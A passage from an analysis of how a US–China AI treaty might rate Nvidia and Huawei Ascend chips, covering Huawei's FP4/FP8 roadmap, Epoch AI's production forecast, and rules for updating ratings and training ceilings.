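A fixed exchange rate between the two companies' chips would quickly become inaccurate. If a treaty signed in 2025 had let China own 3.2 Ascend chips for each Nvidia chip, the Nvidia side would have about 5.5 times China's throughput with late-2026 chips and 0.8 to 1.6 times with 2028 chips. If the parties instead signed at the end of 2026 and used a rate of 17.5, China would have 3.5 to 7 times the Nvidia side's throughput in 2028. Memory ratios change less, but the bandwidth gap still roughly doubles between the first two rows and then halves within months.

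### Huawei's four-bit speeds

Much of the later narrowing comes from the increase in FP4 speed relative to FP8 on Huawei's roadmap, from twice as fast on the 950DT and 960DT to about four times as fast on the 970 and 980. Huawei describes the 980's figures as preliminary.

| Chip | Due | FP8 (petaFLOP/s) | FP4 (petaFLOP/s) | TPP from FP8 | TPP from FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | 2027 | 2 | 4 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
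| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 28,800 | 56,000 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 57,600 | 112,000 |

Because TPP counts only a chip's highest score, it rises 3.5-fold from the 960DT to the 970, while 8-bit speed rises only 1.8-fold. Suppose China had filled its allowance with 100,000 960DTs. It could replace them with only about 28,600 of the 970s, and its 8-bit speed would fall from 200 to 103 exaFLOPs per second. It would break even only if it did all its training in 4-bit precision.

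The mismatch with Nvidia's chips is just as large. A 970 would count as 1.4 B200s under a TPP cap but would do only 72 percent of a B200's work in FP8. Per unit of TPP, the B200 would therefore do 1.9 times as much 8-bit training work as the 970.

Huawei could physically disable the fast FP4 circuits and cut the 970's TPP roughly in half, but the chip would then be much slower at inference. The parties could instead rate chips by FP8 speed alone, but that creates the opposite error, underrating the chip. If an FP4 operation is worth 0.7 of an operation on longer numbers, a 970 training in FP4 would do 2.7 times the work its rating implied. Neither error occurs with the 910C, which has no FP4, so negotiators who tested a formula only on today's reference fleets would miss both.

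### Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei

Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's competitiveness gets less detailed the further ahead it goes. It includes a model of production through 2028 and a rough scenario for 2030. For 2031 it has only Huawei's target of 400 million transistors per square millimeter on its phone chips, which depends on manufacturing advances that have not happened yet.

The forecast's main measure is "effective" compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's rating in H100-equivalents. Despite the name, it is a theoretical figure that leaves out memory, networking and software. The rating is also ambiguous, because Epoch AI's main text bases it on TPP, while a note defines it as the chip's FP8 speed divided by the H100's. The two methods agree on the 950DT, but a 970 would be worth 3.5 H100s by TPP and 1.8 by FP8.

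To forecast production, Epoch AI assumes that the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. It starts with SemiAnalysis' estimates of the wafers that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT will devote to this memory, which rise from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of this output at first and 65 percent by 2028, and adds memory from a smaller supplier. It then allows five months from wafer to finished chip and converts the memory into a mix of Ascend models.

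| Year and memory supply | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | Under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million |
| 2028, Chinese memory only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled memory | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic Chinese supply | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The smuggling row is a stress test that assumes more smuggling than Epoch AI considers plausible. With Chinese memory only, the gap is more than 20-fold even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. Huawei's output is higher relative to Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, at 3.2 percent in 2028.

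For its 2030 scenario, Epoch AI had to guess the Ascend 980's speed, and put it at 16 petaFLOPs per second in FP4. Huawei's roadmap now gives 28, which raises the scenario by 75 percent in FP4. In FP8, the new figures lower it by 10 percent if Epoch AI assumed that FP8 would run at half the FP4 speed.

If the forecast is about right, a bad correction factor would do little harm in the next two years. Huawei could not make enough chips to reach a common limit set near Nvidia's output, although China's existing Nvidia chips would count toward it. The factor would matter more around 2030, when Huawei could have enough memory to approach a limit. By then it would be selling chips that nobody had measured when the parties fixed the factor.

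### Rules for updating the count

Peak ratings for existing chips should need little revision, but the parties would still have to add new chips, decide how to weight operations in new number formats, and adjust ceilings as developers learn to do more with less computing. The table compares five ways to make these updates.

| Rule | If the parties cannot agree | Effect on chips already owned | Incentive to delay declaring a chip |
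|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference chip | The unit stays the same | None | Weak |
| Scheduled re-rating | Old ratings remain | May count for more after a review | Strong before a review |
| Automatic formula | Updates continue | Can change whenever the data change | Depends on which way the ceiling moves |
| Ceilings that fall over time | Ceilings keep falling | Owners may have to retire chips | Weak for chips, strong for algorithms |
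| Expiry and renegotiation | The limit ends | Uncertain after the expiry date | Strong near expiry |

A **fixed reference chip**, such as the H100, gives owners the most certainty. But it can't be used to value number formats it doesn't support, such as FP4 in the H100's case. The parties would need a separate rule for new formats, or the unit would gradually become less relevant to training, as APP did.

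**Scheduled re-rating** can correct such mistakes, but it hurts owners who relied on the old ratings. In the sample table of ratings, China could own 344,000 910Cs at a negotiated value of 735 points each. If a review raised the value to the peak rating of 789, China would have to retire about 24,000 of them. The parties could apply new ratings only to chips made after the review, but then both sides would rush to build as many as possible before it. A common review date also encourages a state to hold back a new chip until after that date, so that its first rating lasts for a full cycle. The parties could prevent this by starting each chip type's cycle on the day its owner declares it.

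An **automatic formula** avoids a vote. GAO's 2000 report describes a proposal from Sandia National Laboratory to tie export thresholds to processors already in mass production, with a new determination every six months. Some experts preferred to use a computer's rank on the public Top 500 list of supercomputers. Using actual sales would have prevented the mistaken forecast of 2002, though critics doubted that the sales data would be reliable. In a treaty, such a formula would favor the side with the faster chips. If the ceiling followed the fastest chip on the market, Nvidia's move from the B200 to Rubin would raise it 3.5-fold in FP4, and Huawei could not come close to using the extra allowance. Nvidia would therefore want to declare its chips early, although both companies would want to declare late if a new chip lowered the ceiling.

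**Falling ceilings** would offset the progress in algorithms and data that Scher and colleagues expect. To hold capability roughly steady, a treaty could use:

**Ceiling after t years = initial ceiling × (1/2)^(t ÷ h)**

Here h is the number of years algorithms take to halve the computing needed for a given result. If h were one year, a limit of 10^24 operations would fall to 1.25 × 10^23 after three years. The MTOPS thresholds rose instead, because they were meant to restrict only computers that rivals could not easily get elsewhere.

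A falling ceiling works better for training runs than for hardware. If a hardware ceiling fell at the same rate, an allowance of 100,000 B200s would shrink to 12,500 in three years, and few governments would agree to scrap that many working chips. A falling ceiling on training runs leaves the chips legal for other work. The parties would still have to estimate h, and a developer who had found a much better algorithm would have a good reason to keep it secret.

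**Expiry** forces the parties to negotiate, but it favors the side that would do better without a limit. That would be the United States under Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia could outproduce Huawei about 100-fold in 2028. Both sides might also stockpile chips as the expiry date approached. It would be safer to let only the table of ratings expire. The cap would continue, and the highest speed from a joint test would serve as a temporary rating.

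Under the MIRI draft, the technical director may make urgent changes to the thresholds for 30 days, after which either the United States or China can veto their continuation. Quick changes make sense for training limits because the Nvidia reference fleet, at 40 percent of its peak BF16 speed, could perform 10^24 operations in less than three hours. A threshold that took months to lower would be of little use in an emergency.

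The veto risks deadlock, and the old threshold returns if the two governments disagree. A state that had just found a way to train dangerous models below the old threshold could wait out the 30 days and block the change. The draft would also need a rule to prevent the director from getting around a veto by reissuing the same change.

Urgent changes would be more disruptive if they covered hardware. If the director halved the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters, an owner with six B200s, the most the draft now allows, would be in violation and would have to move or disconnect some of them, perhaps only to put them back a month later. Restricting the emergency power to lowering the limits on training would avoid this.

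Changes to hardware limits need much longer notice. American law required the president to notify Congress 60 days before changing the computer threshold, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the explanation for the switch to APP did not fully meet the law's requirements. That switch mostly relaxed the controls. Owners who had to retire chips or move them to monitored sites would need more than 60 days, and foreign inspectors would have to check that they had done it.
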